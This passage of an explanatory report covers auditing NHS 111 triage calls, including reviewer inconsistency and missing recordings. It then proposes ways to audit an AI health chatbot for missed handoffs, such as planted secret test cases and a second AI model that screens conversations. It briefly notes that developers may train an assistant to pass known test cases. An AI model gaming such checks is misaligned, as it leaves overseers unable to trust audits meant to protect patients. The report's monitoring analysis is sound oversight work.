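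Some of those 222 flags would be justified, because a call can be unsafe even if the patient turns out to be well. But a service cannot count flags as missed handoffs without a second step, in which someone finds out what happened to the patient or several clinicians agree on a verdict.

Individual reviewers are not consistent either. *Development and testing of the KERNset* describes a Dutch tool for scoring triage calls. Raters who scored the same call twice gave the same score on 55.1% of items and came within one point on 84.1%. Reviewers are also inconsistent when they work from written records. In *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care*, clinicians judged urgency from reports produced by software that had interviewed the patients. Agreement between clinicians was 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance. When one doctor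 judged 50 reports a second time, agreement with the earlier answers was only 0.55.

SECAmb requires its auditors to take part in "levelling" every quarter. An advisor who fails an audit can also appeal, and two other auditors then score the call again. Nobody can appeal against a pass, so appeals correct auditors who were too strict but not those who overlooked a danger. To find missed dangers, a service could slip calls with known misses into each auditor's workload and count how many the auditor catches.

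Reviewers should first judge a case without knowing the outcome, because knowing that someone died makes every earlier symptom look like a warning. They should also ask two questions that are narrower than whether the call was good: "Should this person have gone to a clinician, given what they said?" and "Which unasked question could have changed the answer?" Asking both helps reviewers tell a wrong judgement from a missing fact.

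### Calls that nobody could replay

NHS 111 providers must record all calls from the public. Under NHS England's reporting rules, a call counts as triaged only if a recording is available for review, which gives providers a reason to make the recordings that an audit needs.

The separate Covid-19 line set up in March 2020 was also supposed to record its calls. According to its contract manager, one provider did not start recording until 7 April. The provider had assumed that the terms of the dormant pandemic flu service applied, and under those terms recording was off by default and cost extra. The other providers had a recording function, but HSSIB received no recordings from the line.

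Recordings of some calls to the ordinary 111 service were also missing. HSSIB heard that some new sites could not record calls and that some remote clinicians did not know how to switch recording on. The NHS's *CCAS Audit & Assurance Policy* (2020) required the clinicians who rang Covid-19 patients back to audit their own calls every month and review those of colleagues. A clinician who overlooked a symptom during a call may well overlook it again in a self-audit, and nobody else can find it without a recording.

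HSSIB recommended that contracts for such emergency services require recording. In a reply received in January 2023, NHS England confirmed that the dormant contract includes the requirement, but left the decision to activate it until the next emergency. People will then have to decide in the same kind of rush as in 2020, when they overlooked recording.

### An audit for an AI assistant

An AI company can easily avoid this problem because a chatbot conversation is already text. The company can store every message with the version of the model, its instructions and the triggers it checked. The NHS has a similar arrangement for its own software, NHS Pathways. NHS Digital's *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API* describes a licence condition requiring providers to send in triage data in real time after each phone assessment.

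The company usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards. Lewis and colleagues could match many callers to hospital records by NHS number and date of birth, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address. The published tests of chatbots described earlier mostly used written cases, and OpenAI's physician panel judged replies rather than what happened to users. The closest example from real use is the Finnish study of a rule-based tool, in which researchers examined all 21 assessments that had downgraded an urgent case. A company would have to combine several methods to do the same for a chatbot.

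The company should first define which cases count as kept by the assistant. Many users stop replying, and they should be counted separately from those who received complete advice. The NHS 111 data grouped abandoned calls with calls that ended in complete advice. Someone who leaves just after a question about chest pain belongs in the risky group. Clinicians can then review a weighted sample of the kind described above.

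The assistant can also ask users a day or two later how they are and whether they sought care, and hand off anyone who has got worse. The replies may undercount missed handoffs, because very ill people may not answer. Suppose 150 of 10,000 kept cases were missed handoffs, and 20% of those users reply, compared with 40% of the others. Of the 3,970 users who reply, 30 would have had a missed handoff. The apparent rate would be 0.8%, when the true rate is 1.5%. The company should therefore try harder to reach a random sample of those who did not reply, for example by phone.

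Some users may agree to let the company link their conversations to their medical records. The company should ask for consent before anyone knows the outcome, because being harmed may make people more or less willing to agree. It should also decide in advance which events to look for and how many days after the conversation to look. As with NHS 111, a hospital admission is a reason to read the conversation, but it doesn't prove that the assistant missed a handoff.

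Planted test cases can show whether the assistant asks for the fact that matters. The Dutch pairs of invented cases, which differed in a single answer, are a good model. Software can run thousands of test conversations overnight, but people should play some of the patients. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did better than real people at using chatbots. The cases also have to stay secret, or developers may train the assistant to pass them.

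A second AI model can read every kept conversation, which no team of clinicians could do. If it flagged 80% of the misses and 5% of the other cases, it would flag 120 misses and about 490 other cases. Clinicians who checked every flagged case would find a miss in about one in five, compared with one in 67 in a random sample.

The screening model would still leave 30 misses among nearly 9,400 unflagged cases. Clinicians would have to check some of those cases to find any of these misses, and a random sample of 300 would have only about a 60% chance of including at least one. The risk of undetected misses is greatest if the screening model makes the same mistakes as the assistant. The company should therefore test the screening model on known misses and keep the random sample, even when the flagged cases alone could fill the clinicians' time.

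When clinicians confirm that the assistant missed a handoff, the company can search all its logs for conversations in which the assistant made the same mistake, and contact those users while it may still help them. This would be very hard for a telephone service to do.

Every change to the model or its instructions makes earlier audits less relevant. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a company would need to review about 1,500 randomly chosen conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that misses had doubled from 1.5% to 3%. Few companies will do that for every update. They can instead run the same planted cases on each version before release and compare the results directly. Replaying old conversations is less useful, because once the new version asks a different question, the user's recorded reply no longer answers it.

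The company can then give the new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Both groups will have the same mix of problems, so a winter rise in pneumonia won't look like a fault in the update. Clinicians should review cases that each version didn't hand off, without knowing which version handled them, and the company should decide beforehand how many missed handoffs would make it withdraw the new one.
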